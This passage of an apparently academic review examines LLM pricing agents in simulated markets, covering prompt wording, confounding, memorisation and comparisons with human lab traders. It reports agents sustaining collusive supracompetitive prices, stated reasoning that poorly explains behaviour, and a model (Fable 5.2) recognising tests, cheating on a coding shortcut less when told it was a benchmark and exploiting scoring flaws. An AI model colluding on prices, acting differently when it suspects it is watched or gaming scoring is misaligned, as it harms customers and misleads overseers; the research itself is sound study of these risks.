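Fish and colleagues asked 20 fresh agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and all 40 said yes. This rules out the explanation that the undercutting prompt taught the agents a fact about demand they didn't know. The sentence about undercutting may still have worked as a reminder, because an agent can know a fact when asked about it and yet give it little weight when setting a price. The two prompts also differ in several phrases, so the experiment cannot show which phrase moved the price. Testing that would take further versions, each with one phrase removed.

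When one firm used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the Nash price. The agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival but earned less. A merchant who expected competitors to use the profit prompt would therefore have a reason to choose the undercutting prompt. This matters for the claim about delegated pricing because firms will revise prompts that lose money.

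Fish and colleagues then tried to lower prices by making the agents less patient. They added to the undercutting prompt that profit sooner is always preferable to profit later, and completed 12 runs. The average price was almost unchanged at 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The contrast with Keppo and colleagues' zero discount factor is smaller than it looks, because an agent that values tomorrow's dollar at 99 cents also prefers money sooner but has almost as much reason as a fully patient agent to keep prices high. The two groups also used different models.

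Wording had a similar effect in an auction. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the higher bidder paid its own bid, so competition should push bids up to the item's full value. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other a reminder that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each prompt, agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second. Both reminders are true, and a company could include either in its instructions without considering how it would affect bids.

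In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, again with 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, so the high prices were not specific to GPT-4. But if both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. Prices must therefore have varied a good deal between firms, runs or rounds, and the average describes a typical market poorly. Fish and colleagues also ran only the profit prompt, so the check shows that a newer model can keep prices high, but not that it responds to the wording as GPT-4 did.

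### Other models and other pairings

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' test of prompt wording with DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4, largely to save money. The market, prompts, notes and number of runs per prompt (21) stayed the same. The profit prompt again led to higher prices and profits than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower than with GPT-4. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. The finding that the profit prompt leads to higher prices therefore holds for both models, but the finding that agents charge supracompetitive prices with either prompt does not hold for DeepSeek-V3.1.

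Keppo and colleagues changed the agents rather than the wording. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that anyone can download. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if the prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

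A patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at a price of 1.62, almost exactly midway between the 1.80 reached by two patient agents and the price reached by two impatient ones. We would expect this if each impatient agent lowered the price by a fixed amount, with no extra effect from the mismatch. The result supports the claim that one impatient firm lowers prices for everybody, which is more modest than Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that differences in patience themselves disrupt coordination.

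Model size made little difference to the price. When a 14-billion-parameter agent replaced one of the larger agents, the average price was 1.78, although prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. When the language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended at 1.51 or 1.58, depending on whether the program kept learning during the run. A competition authority should therefore not count on differences in model size to keep prices down, but mixing different kinds of software might help.

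Adding a third seller raised the average price from 1.80 to 2.00, which is the monopoly price for a market with three firms. Prices then fell to 1.63 with four patient agents and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report the prices for three, four and five agents as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they measure each market against the Nash price for two firms. The Nash price falls as firms enter, to about 1.37 with three firms, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those figures, prices were 46%, 23% and 15% too high, so even five sellers did not bring prices down to the competitive level. Because the five agents never settled, the figure for them is the lowest of their five prices in round 1,000, and most of them charged more.

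Changing the model family had the largest effect. Keppo and colleagues repeated some pairings five times each with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and two patient agents settled at 2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price, each firm would earn about 23.9, barely more than the 22.29 it would earn under competition, while customers would pay 57% more than the competitive price. This is hard to call successful collusion, and poor judgement about demand is at least as likely an explanation. The impatient GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake, charging 1.05 when an agent interested only in the current round's profit should have charged about 1.47.

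Both studies tested whether a short instruction could prevent high prices. Keppo and colleagues told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without saying how, and the price set by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price each firm would earn about 2.2, a tenth of its competitive profit. When one of the two agents could not see its rival's past prices, the same instruction led to an average price of 1.44, close to the Nash price. The instruction's effect therefore depended on the price history the agents received.

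Garra's milder warning told the agents that someone was monitoring the market. In seven runs with the profit prompt, the warning lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six runs still ended above the Nash price. In seven runs with the undercutting prompt, the average rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.45. Garra lowered the price with the profit prompt further, to 1.51, by leaving the prompt unchanged and deducting a penalty from the profits of firms that kept their prices high. The agents saw only the reduced profits, not the rule. Seven runs are too few to rank these measures with confidence. Still, a firm or regulator that relies on an instruction against collusion would have to test it on the exact system in use and retest it whenever the model changes.

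### When one changed fact brings others with it

The experiments described so far changed the agent's instructions. Many others change a fact instead, such as a cost, a price or a customer's income, to measure the effect of that fact alone. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows why isolating that effect is harder with a language model than with people.

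A simulated shopper might buy a carton of juice as long as it costs no more than 50 cents above the rival brand. If the prompt gives a price of $4 and doesn't mention the rival, the model fills in a rival price of about $4, and the shopper buys. If the next prompt gives a price of $6, the model fills in an expensive shop where every brand costs about $6, and the shopper buys again. The experimenter concludes that price has no effect, but the shopper would have refused the $6 carton if the rival had stayed at $4. This is confounding, in which something else that affects the outcome, here the rival's price, changes along with the treatment.

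Gui and Toubia found this pattern with 40 grocery products and GPT-4o-mini. They varied each price from zero to twice its regular level and asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. None of these details should depend on a randomly chosen price. They then asked both the model and about 1,000 people recruited to represent the United States population whether they would buy. As prices rose, people bought less, but the simulated customers bought more at first and less only at higher prices, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

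They trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The juice costs $6" can mean that a shop has just set the price at $6 for an experiment, or that juice normally costs $6 there. Only the second reading justifies guesses about the rest of the shop. Models tend to take that reading because most of the text they learn from records prices as they happened to be. A better model would not solve this, because no answer can be right for both readings.

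Simulated firms can have the same problem. Suppose an experimenter raises an agent's unit cost from 1.00 to 1.20 to see how much of the increase it passes on to customers. If the model assumes that the rival's cost rose too, as it would after a jump in fuel prices, the agent can expect to lose few sales by raising its price. The experiment then mixes the response to a cost increase at one firm with the response to an increase across the industry. Horton and colleagues' minimum-wage experiment had the same problem with the typical wage.

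Stating the missing facts in the prompt can introduce new errors. Adding demographic details brought the simulated demand closer to the human answers but did not fix it. When Gui and Toubia also stated the competing product's price, every simulated customer bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and none bought it above. Real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs, and some prefer Coke even when it costs more. Mentioning the competing price had made it the only thing that counted, which psychologists call focalism. In another test, they expanded each person's description from 14 characteristics to 30, and the error first fell and then rose again. A researcher can adjust human data for income after people have answered, but in a simulation the adjustment goes into the prompt and can change the answer.

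Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the researchers drew the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees one price and does not know it was drawn this way. Across the GPT models they tried, the error fell by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between the simulated and human shares of buyers fell from 53.2 to 39.7 percentage points, which is still large. The revised prompt also tells the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, whereas the original told it to be the customer, so some of the improvement may come from the new role.

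Additional training on the human survey answers helped far more. It cut the error on product types left out of the training to 0.134, and to 0.113 when both the training and the test prompts explained the random prices. But this requires surveying real people, an expense many researchers hoped to avoid by simulating.

Whether an experimenter should disclose the design depends on what the agent stands in for. In a study of human managers, the experimenter can reasonably ask the model to predict what a manager would do when costs change at random. Disclosure doesn't suit a study of delegated pricing, because no firm would tell its pricing agent that a researcher had drawn its costs from a range, and because it tells the model that it is in an experiment. It makes more sense to resolve the ambiguity in words a firm might use, for instance that its own supplier has raised prices and that competitors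 buy elsewhere. The experimenter can then copy Gui and Toubia's first test and ask the agent, in separate runs, what it assumes about its rival's costs. If the answers change with the treatment, the prompt is still too ambiguous.

### Stated reasons and causes

The reasons an LLM agent writes down for its prices often sound sensible, but they may not explain why it set those prices. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into colluding with others. It answered that it would not, because such conduct is illegal and unethical. But in the researchers' own experiment, agents built on an earlier version of GPT-4 had already kept prices far above the competitive level, so the answer gave merchants no good reason to feel reassured.

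The agents' working notes are closer to the decision than a general promise of that kind. Fish and colleagues split the plans from their main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They used another model to compare the meaning of these sentences, and classified 221 as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt, and those agents also charged more. Higher prices therefore occurred alongside worry about price wars, but the prompt could have caused both without the worry affecting prices.

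To separate these possibilities, they developed a test called implantation. They chose three sentences that advised against starting a price war, all written by agents with the profit prompt. They then reset each of the 42 original runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its insights, and had the model set that round's price again. They did this with every sentence, for both agents in every run and for each of rounds 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices. On average, these were 0.039 higher than the agents' original prices in the same rounds. The average rise was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt.

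This test would be impossible with human managers, because their memories cannot be replaced. It shows that the content of the notes affects the next price, in the direction a human reader would expect. A second set of implants, four sentences in favour of undercutting, supports this. Tested in the same way in 4,032 cases, they lowered prices by 0.038. The second set matters because Fish and colleagues compared the new prices with the original ones, not with prices after a neutral implant, and erasing the insights could by itself have moved prices. But they erased the insights in both sets, and prices rose in one and fell in the other, so the erasure cannot explain the difference between the two.

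The test does not show that fear of price wars is the main reason for the high prices. With the undercutting prompt, an implant raised the average price by 0.058 near the beginning of the runs, while the average price at the end was 0.216 above the Nash price. Fish and colleagues did not follow the market for the next 250 rounds to see whether the increase lasted. Fewer than three in every thousand sentences in the agents' own plans were about price wars. The smaller response with the profit prompt may mean, as Fish and colleagues suggest, that those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. But if their early prices were already higher, they may only have had less room to raise them. The implant changed text that the agent received, so the test does not directly show how the model computed a price from that text.

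Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the prices by estimating how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous round. A price cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a reduction in the agent's price in the next round of about 0.010 with the profit prompt, but only 0.002 with the undercutting prompt. They describe this as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper with the profit prompt.

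The direction fits, but the punishment is very mild. In this market, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to about 1.66 for one round gains 7.42. If the rival responded as strongly as the estimates for the profit prompt suggest, it would lower its own price by about 0.027 in the next round and by roughly half as much in each round after that. These reductions together would cost the first firm about 2.6, so the cut would still be profitable. Agents may react more sharply to a large cut than to the small changes that make up most of such data. An experimenter could test this by forcing one agent to make a large cut and recording how the other responds. The current estimates show that agents respond to each other, but not that the response is strong enough to keep prices high.

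Garra's replication gives another reason for caution. He repeated the analysis of notes and prices with DeepSeek-V3.1 but could not afford the implantation test. Most sentences about avoiding price wars again came from agents with the profit prompt. But agents now responded more strongly to the rival's price with the undercutting prompt (0.165, compared with 0.077 for the profit prompt), the reverse of the earlier pattern. Garra notes that his agents settled early, which could distort these estimates. Still, agents with the profit prompt had higher prices and weaker retaliation in his experiment, so steeper punishment cannot be the general explanation for the prompt's effect on prices.

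Some researchers have asked whether regulators could detect collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices in markets with two and three firms. For the two-firm markets, they used another model to list the causes each agent mentioned, for example that the rival's price affects its own. They then compared the list with statistical patterns in the data, such as whether the rival's past prices help to predict the agent's next price. The agents whose stated causes best matched these patterns were not the ones that set competitive prices. With three firms, GPT-5 had the best match and still charged more than the Nash price. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative intentions but described the causes of its behaviour poorly.

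These results are evidence against using written reasoning as the only safeguard, but the matching scores are a weak measure of honesty. In the two-firm markets, some of the links between price, sales and profit come from the demand formula, so an agent can score well by describing the market correctly, whatever its reasons for choosing its price. In the three-firm markets, Lee and Park count only whether one firm's reasoning mentions another firm's price. A perfect match can show little more than that all three firms mention each other's prices and that their prices move together.

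Researchers also infer motives from behaviour alone. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents decide how much to produce of two goods. In some runs each agent ended up with one good to itself and never returned to the other, although returning would have raised its profit in the short term. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents understood that a return would provoke retaliation. But the agents might equally have stopped experimenting once their notes recorded a profitable plan. Here too, a simple test would be to put one agent back into the market it had abandoned and see how the other responds. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, quote their agents' reasoning at length but describe it as suggestive, and say their experiments do not identify how the agents come to charge high prices.

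### Reporting the spread

All the experiments in the following table use the same two-firm market, with a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925.

| Model | Instruction to both agents | Runs | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Undercutting prompt | 21 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | Profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit prompt | 7 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit prompt with a warning about monitoring | 7 | 1.58 |
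| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting prompt | 7 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Discount factor 0.95 | 10 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Discount factor 0 | 10 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Discount factor 0.95 | 5 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | Discount factor 0.95 and an instruction not to collude | 5 | 1.04 |

The averages run from just above cost to well above the monopoly price. A paper that reported only one row, with a narrow margin of error, would overstate how much anyone knows about "LLM pricing". Twenty-one runs with one prompt measure only how much the price varies by chance with that prompt, so adding more would not show how a different wording would affect the price.

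Experimenters should therefore vary the wording, the model and the memory in combination, since the effect of one can depend on another. They could ask several people who set prices for a living to write the instruction they would give such an agent, and use all the versions. Eight instructions, three models and two forms of memory make 48 combinations, or 480 runs at ten runs each. Experimenters should also run at least a smaller check on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Lin and colleagues tested three temperatures. These experiments need not be expensive. Garra spent roughly $100 on all his experiments by using a cheap model through a commercial service, although Keppo and colleagues needed more than 2,000 hours of computing for 100 runs on their own machines.

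The experimenter should fix the list of combinations before seeing any prices and publish the result for every one, including those in which the agents competed. The range of results and the share of combinations with prices above the Nash price are more informative than an overall average, which depends on how many prompts of each kind are on the list. The paper should also include the full prompts, the exact model version, the form of the history, and what the software kept or deleted between rounds.

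A wide spread in results is a useful finding about delegated pricing, because firms will write different instructions and buy different models, and a regulator needs to know which choices raise prices. But it is a reason to doubt claims about human managers, whose pricing habits do not depend on whether a researcher ended a paragraph with a remark about profitability or one about undercutting. If a simulated manager's habits do, the experimenter can make it cautious or aggressive by changing that sentence, and only data from real managers can show which version resembles them.

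## Checking whether the model recognises the experiment

Agreement between a simulated manager and real ones proves little if the model's training text described how the real ones behaved. This problem is memorisation, in which a model reproduces results or rules from its training text instead of working out a decision. Evaluation awareness is a separate problem, in which the model recognises that it is in a test or simulation and may behave differently as a result. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model may infer that an unfamiliar market is a test because all the customers write in the same style, or it may repeat a textbook result without recognising the test.

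### How training text can produce a replication

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse an offer of $1, although someone who cared only about money would accept it. Proposers commonly offer $4 or $5. Economists have run the game since 1982, and many textbooks and newspaper columns describe the results.

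Suppose an LLM agent in a $10 ultimatum game offers $5 and refuses $1. This matches the human result, but there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned something general about how people react to unfair treatment, or it may have learned that descriptions of this game usually report offers of 40% to 50%. Only the first would help predict a negotiation that nobody has studied.

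Market experiments carry the same risk. Before Fish and colleagues ran theirs, Calvano and colleagues had published both the market's parameters and the finding that pricing programs can learn to charge high prices in it. The GPT-4 agents could have picked up that finding in training. They could not have been trained on Fish and colleagues' paper, because it appeared in 2024 and the model dates from June 2023. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which researchers used to repeat the experiment, both came out after the paper and may have been trained on it, so the repetitions are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 priced below the Nash level on average with the undercutting prompt, so any earlier exposure to the research did not dictate its prices.

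### Checks for memorisation and their gaps

Copying is easier to spot in a long answer, such as a computer program, than in a single number. In a coding test reported in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the security company Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the published fix from training. A price of 1.90 looks the same whether the agent remembered it or worked it out, so market researchers have to look for memorisation indirectly.

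The easiest check is to give a fresh copy of the model the prompt without the study's name, then ask which experiment it resembles and how that experiment came out. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, leading models identified the underlying social experiment in roughly half of cases. A correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that the agent used it when choosing. For example, Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high although the model knew that undercutting sells more. A model that can't name the study may still have absorbed its finding from many retellings.

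Researchers can also change the names and payoffs. Some changes only disguise the experiment, as when Fish and colleagues multiplied every cost and price by 3.2 or 10. This would stop a model from reusing a memorised figure of 1.47, but not from reusing the memorised finding that agents in such markets end up charging high prices. A stronger check changes the right answer. If μ, the measure of product difference, rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in the same demand formula, the Nash price goes from 1.473 to about 1.80 and the monopoly price from 1.925 to about 2.19. An agent that learns from its sales should end up charging more, while one that repeats published figures would stay near the old prices.

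Even so, a model may recognise the market from its structure and adjust its behaviour. If changing a name or product in the prompt changes the model's responses, the cause may be the ordinary sensitivity to wording described earlier rather than memory. Researchers who want to make claims about people also have no human data for the altered version, because participants in the published experiments played the original.

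Unpublished designs avoid that difficulty if someone has already collected the human answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in the training text. This is good evidence that the model was not simply reproducing results from its training text. But a new survey experiment usually varies an old idea, so a model can predict its results well from what similar studies tend to find. That is a legitimate way to predict, though it may fail in a market unlike any that researchers have studied. An unpublished design may also stop being a useful test soon after publication, since the next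 model may train on the paper that reports it.

The last check uses events that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. A simulated airline could set fares for a month that the model cannot have read about, and the researcher could compare them with the fares that real airlines charged. Zou and colleagues test on each organisation's later decisions, but this rules out memorisation only for decisions made after the language model's own cutoff. Developers often state cutoffs loosely, and later rounds of training can add newer text. Agents in Vending-Bench 2, the current version of the simulated vending-machine business, can also search the internet for suppliers, and a search that reached the public description of the simulation would make the cutoff irrelevant. Finally, many events continue an existing trend, so an agent can predict next month's fares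 from this month's.

### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, reduce these precautions to one requirement. A researcher can validly use an LLM for prediction only if its training text does not contain the material used to test it (no "leakage").

A little arithmetic shows why the condition has to be strict. Suppose a model predicts managers' decisions correctly with probability a when it has not seen them, and always gets them right when it has. If a share λ of the test cases leaked, then

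measured accuracy = λ + (1 − λ) × a

If λ is 0.3 and a is 0.6, the researcher measures 72% accuracy and reports a useful tool, but it will be right on only 60% of new decisions. Anyone who knew λ could correct the figure, but usually nobody outside the company that trained the model can determine it.

The checks described above can reveal leakage but cannot rule it out. Ludwig and colleagues therefore recommend using models whose developers document the training data and publish the weights, the numbers that training produced. Researchers can then search the training text for the test material and be sure that nobody has updated the model since. Few of the experiments on simulated firms meet this standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither the training text nor the weights of their leading models. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of many of their models, but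 have not released the full training text. A researcher who needs one of these models has to rely on dates and unpublished material, and should say in the paper that leakage remains possible.

Memorisation is most harmful when researchers use the agent as a stand-in for people. The main evidence that it is a good stand-in is that its choices match human choices, but if the experiment's results were in its training data, it can match them without being able to predict what people would do.

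For delegated decisions, it matters what the model remembers. A firm that buys a pricing agent also gets whatever the model has read about economics and the firm's competitors, so this general knowledge is part of the system under study, but knowledge of a benchmark's hidden rules is not, because it will be useless in the firm's own market. Memory does the least harm in theory-building, although Ludwig and colleagues count hypothesis generation as a form of prediction and apply the same condition to it. If the agents suggest a mechanism that an economist already published in 1985, the researcher has lost some time, and a literature search would usually catch the duplication.

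### Claude Fable 5.2 and the vending machine

Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 showed both memorisation and evaluation awareness when Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench 2, tested it in November 2026. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, the model recognised that it was being tested and had read the benchmark's paper. It recalled that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). When a supplier went out of business, the model took it for a trap. It also treated customers' complaints as exam questions and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake.

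It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly. It finished the simulated year in twelfth place with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon finished with $16,484.

The evidence that suspicion cost the model several thousand dollars is weak. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to an unwillingness to take risks, and that the model also had trouble keeping track of earlier events. The score was also not unusually low for an Anthropic model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs in September.

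The suspicions were also partly correct. The public description of the simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lists suppliers who try to exploit the agent, trusted suppliers who go out of business, and customers who demand costly refunds. A model can place a small order because it believes the supplier may fail, or because it believes someone has set the supplier up to fail as a test. Only the second belief is evaluation awareness. To tell which belief led to the small orders, Andon Labs would need to run the same model in a market with the same risk of failure but fewer signs of a test.

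One such sign is the prompt's statement that the agent's "performance will be evaluated after a year" and that only the bank balance will count. A new employer might tell a human manager the same thing, so the statement doesn't necessarily indicate a simulation. But a model trained on the paper could use it to confirm that it is in the experiment.

The episode also shows that memorisation doesn't always inflate a score. Knowing that every product has a reference price should have helped Fable 5.2 choose its own prices, but any help was not enough to make up for the other problems. A researcher who finds that a model knows the rules therefore can't correct the result simply by lowering the score.

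### How often models recognise tests, and what changes when they do

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which suggests that models may recognise a simulated business more easily than a simulated chat. But these models were asked directly, and an agent running a simulated shop may never consider whether the shop is real.

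Researchers have more recently tried to measure recognition that affects a model's decisions. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its words to examine transcripts from its safety audits, in which investigators place the model in difficult situations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the sister model of Fable 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for the earlier models Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 were 36% and 32%.

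Audits are often contrived, so 43% is not an estimate for a market simulation. Cheema's main criticism is that the figure also leaves out how much the behaviour changed and in which direction, which is what a researcher most needs to know. A model could recognise every test and still act exactly as it would in real use. A researcher would rather have an agent with this property, called evaluation invariance, than one that is easy to fool.

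Researchers can measure the effect by changing whether the model believes it is in an experiment and keeping everything else the same. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in a coding environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it. The result comes from a single environment, chosen because the model cheated there, and peralice calls the work very tentative. In the same post, Fable 5.2 also exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of a standard coding task. A model's good conduct in a trap it can recognise may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

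Recognising an experiment doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. The line about a benchmark discouraged cheating in that coding environment, but an agent that believes its customers are simulated might conclude that refusing them refunds harms nobody. So researchers can't assume that simulations always understate misconduct or always exaggerate it.

For pricing, the nearest evidence is Garra's warning about monitoring, which lowered prices with the profit prompt but not with the undercutting prompt. However, that warning was about being watched by an authority, which a firm's agent might also experience in real use. A direct test would run the same pricing market in three versions, one with an added line calling it a benchmark, one with a line saying that the prices will go live in a shop tomorrow, and one with neither. If average prices barely differ between the versions, the model's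 suspicion that it is in an experiment is unlikely to explain the original result. But a model that has already recognised the experiment may not believe the line about the shop, in which case all three versions will give the same price even if suspicion is affecting it.

### People in laboratories also know

Behaviour can still be informative when subjects know they are in an experiment. Smith's students knew they were in a classroom trading imaginary goods, and economists still learned from them. A researcher who rejected LLM agents only because they recognise the experiment would also have to reject most of experimental economics.

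Economists have also measured how much this knowledge matters. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted to some participants that the researchers expected a high response and to others that they expected a low one. The gap between the groups gives an upper limit on how far an ordinary participant's guess about the researchers' wishes could have moved the result. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, small compared with the usual differences between people. The same method would work on LLM agents at far lower cost, and would show whether an agent sets high prices because it has guessed that the paper is about collusion.

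Economists pay people in market experiments according to their decisions, so a careless trade loses them real money even if the goods are imaginary. An LLM agent loses nothing when its simulated shop fails, so the comparison with human participants fails on this point. The agent's reasons for trying come from its training and its prompt, and developers train models partly on simulated tasks with automatic scoring. An agent that recognises such a task may repeat whatever behaviour scored well in training.

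Fable 5.2 also had better grounds for suspicion than most students in economics experiments do. Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants, largely so that future participants will believe the instructions. But designers of business simulations plant fraudulent suppliers and describe them in public, where later models can read about them.

In a group of forty students, a few may suspect a trick, some may have read about the game, and the rest will just trade, so the researcher can compare them. Forty runs of one model all share the same training. If that training included the paper, it did so for every run, and adding more runs makes the average more precise without removing the resulting error.

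Evaluation awareness most weakens claims about delegated decisions. A firm or a competition authority wants to know what the system does with real customers, and an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead them. Claims about human proxies are less affected, because a model can predict what a manager would do even when it knows the manager is imaginary. Gui and Toubia even improved their predictions by telling the model about the experiment. A theorist can also tolerate some awareness, provided that the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on it. If agents keep prices high only in versions of the market that they identify as a study of collusion, the simulation has produced a hypothesis about language models rather than markets.

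## Comparing the agents with human traders in laboratory markets

Laboratory markets provide the cleanest test of whether LLM agents can stand in for people, because people have already played the same games under nearly the same rules. The agents can differ from people in four ways. Their average price or profit may be different. Their prices may follow a different path over the rounds, even if the average matches. They may vary less from one another than people do. And they may respond differently when the experimenter changes the rules, which matters most to anyone who wants to test a policy on agents before trying it on people.

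### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices, and a trade happens when one side accepts the other's price. Stock exchanges work this way, as did Smith's classroom markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) reran Smith's first test with LLM agents. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range, so supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six trades.

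Each turn, the software picked one agent at random and let it make an offer. The offer counted only if it improved on the best standing offer on the same side of the market. If the best bid was $1.80 and the lowest asking price was $2.20, a buyer could raise the bid to $1.90 and wait, or bid $2.20 and trade at once. Each round lasted at most 300 turns. Struski and colleagues ran ten five-round markets with each of three 2026 models. The human figures come from a single group, the students in Smith's first test.

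| Traders | Average price, rounds 1 and 5 | Typical distance of a trade from $2.00, rounds 1 and 5 | Trades, rounds 1 and 5 | Share of possible gains, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | 5, 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 2.6, 3.5 | 47%, 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 5.5, 6.2 | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 5.4, 4.1 | 83%, 72% |

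In the first round with GPT-5.4, the average price was misleading. It was exactly $2.00, closer to the prediction than the students' $1.80, but a typical trade was about 40 cents away from $2.00, compared with 24 cents for the students. High and low prices offset each other in the average, as trades at $1.60 and $2.40 would. The agents also completed fewer than three of the six expected trades and realised less than half of the possible gains.

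The agents' prices also changed differently from the students' over the rounds. The students' trades moved closer to $2.00 in almost every round, while those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve steadily. Only GPT-5.4-mini improved steadily, but its trades in the fifth round were about as scattered as the students' had been in the first.

Most agents improved the standing offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually refused to trade until the gap between the two sides had almost closed, and many rounds reached the turn limit before that happened. Longer rounds might produce more trades, as Struski and colleagues acknowledge. Smith's students could call out offers whenever they liked, so the 300-turn limit has no exact human equivalent. With GPT-5.4-mini, sellers held out for a few more cents while buyers often raised their bids by more than 25 cents, which probably explains why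 its average price stayed above $2.00. Buyers and sellers had symmetric positions, so this difference came from the model rather than the market.

Struski and colleagues conclude that the agents' markets were less efficient than human ones, but they give no efficiency figure for Smith's students. The evidence on prices is stronger, and it is another reason not to treat high prices in the pricing duopolies as proof of collusion.

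### Bubbles and crashes

In an asset-bubble experiment, people trade a share whose value they can all calculate. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each trader four shares and 100 units of cash for 30 rounds. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The software collected everyone's orders and set the single price at which the most shares would trade. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.70 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 in every round. People in such markets often pay far more than a share is worth, hoping to sell at a still higher price, until the price collapses.

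Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with 342 people. The average price with the human traders was 31.31, and the highest was 102. They also ran three markets with each of six models, using 20 copies of the model in each market. The average price in these markets ranged from 13.43 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18.17 for Grok-2, and no price went above 22.

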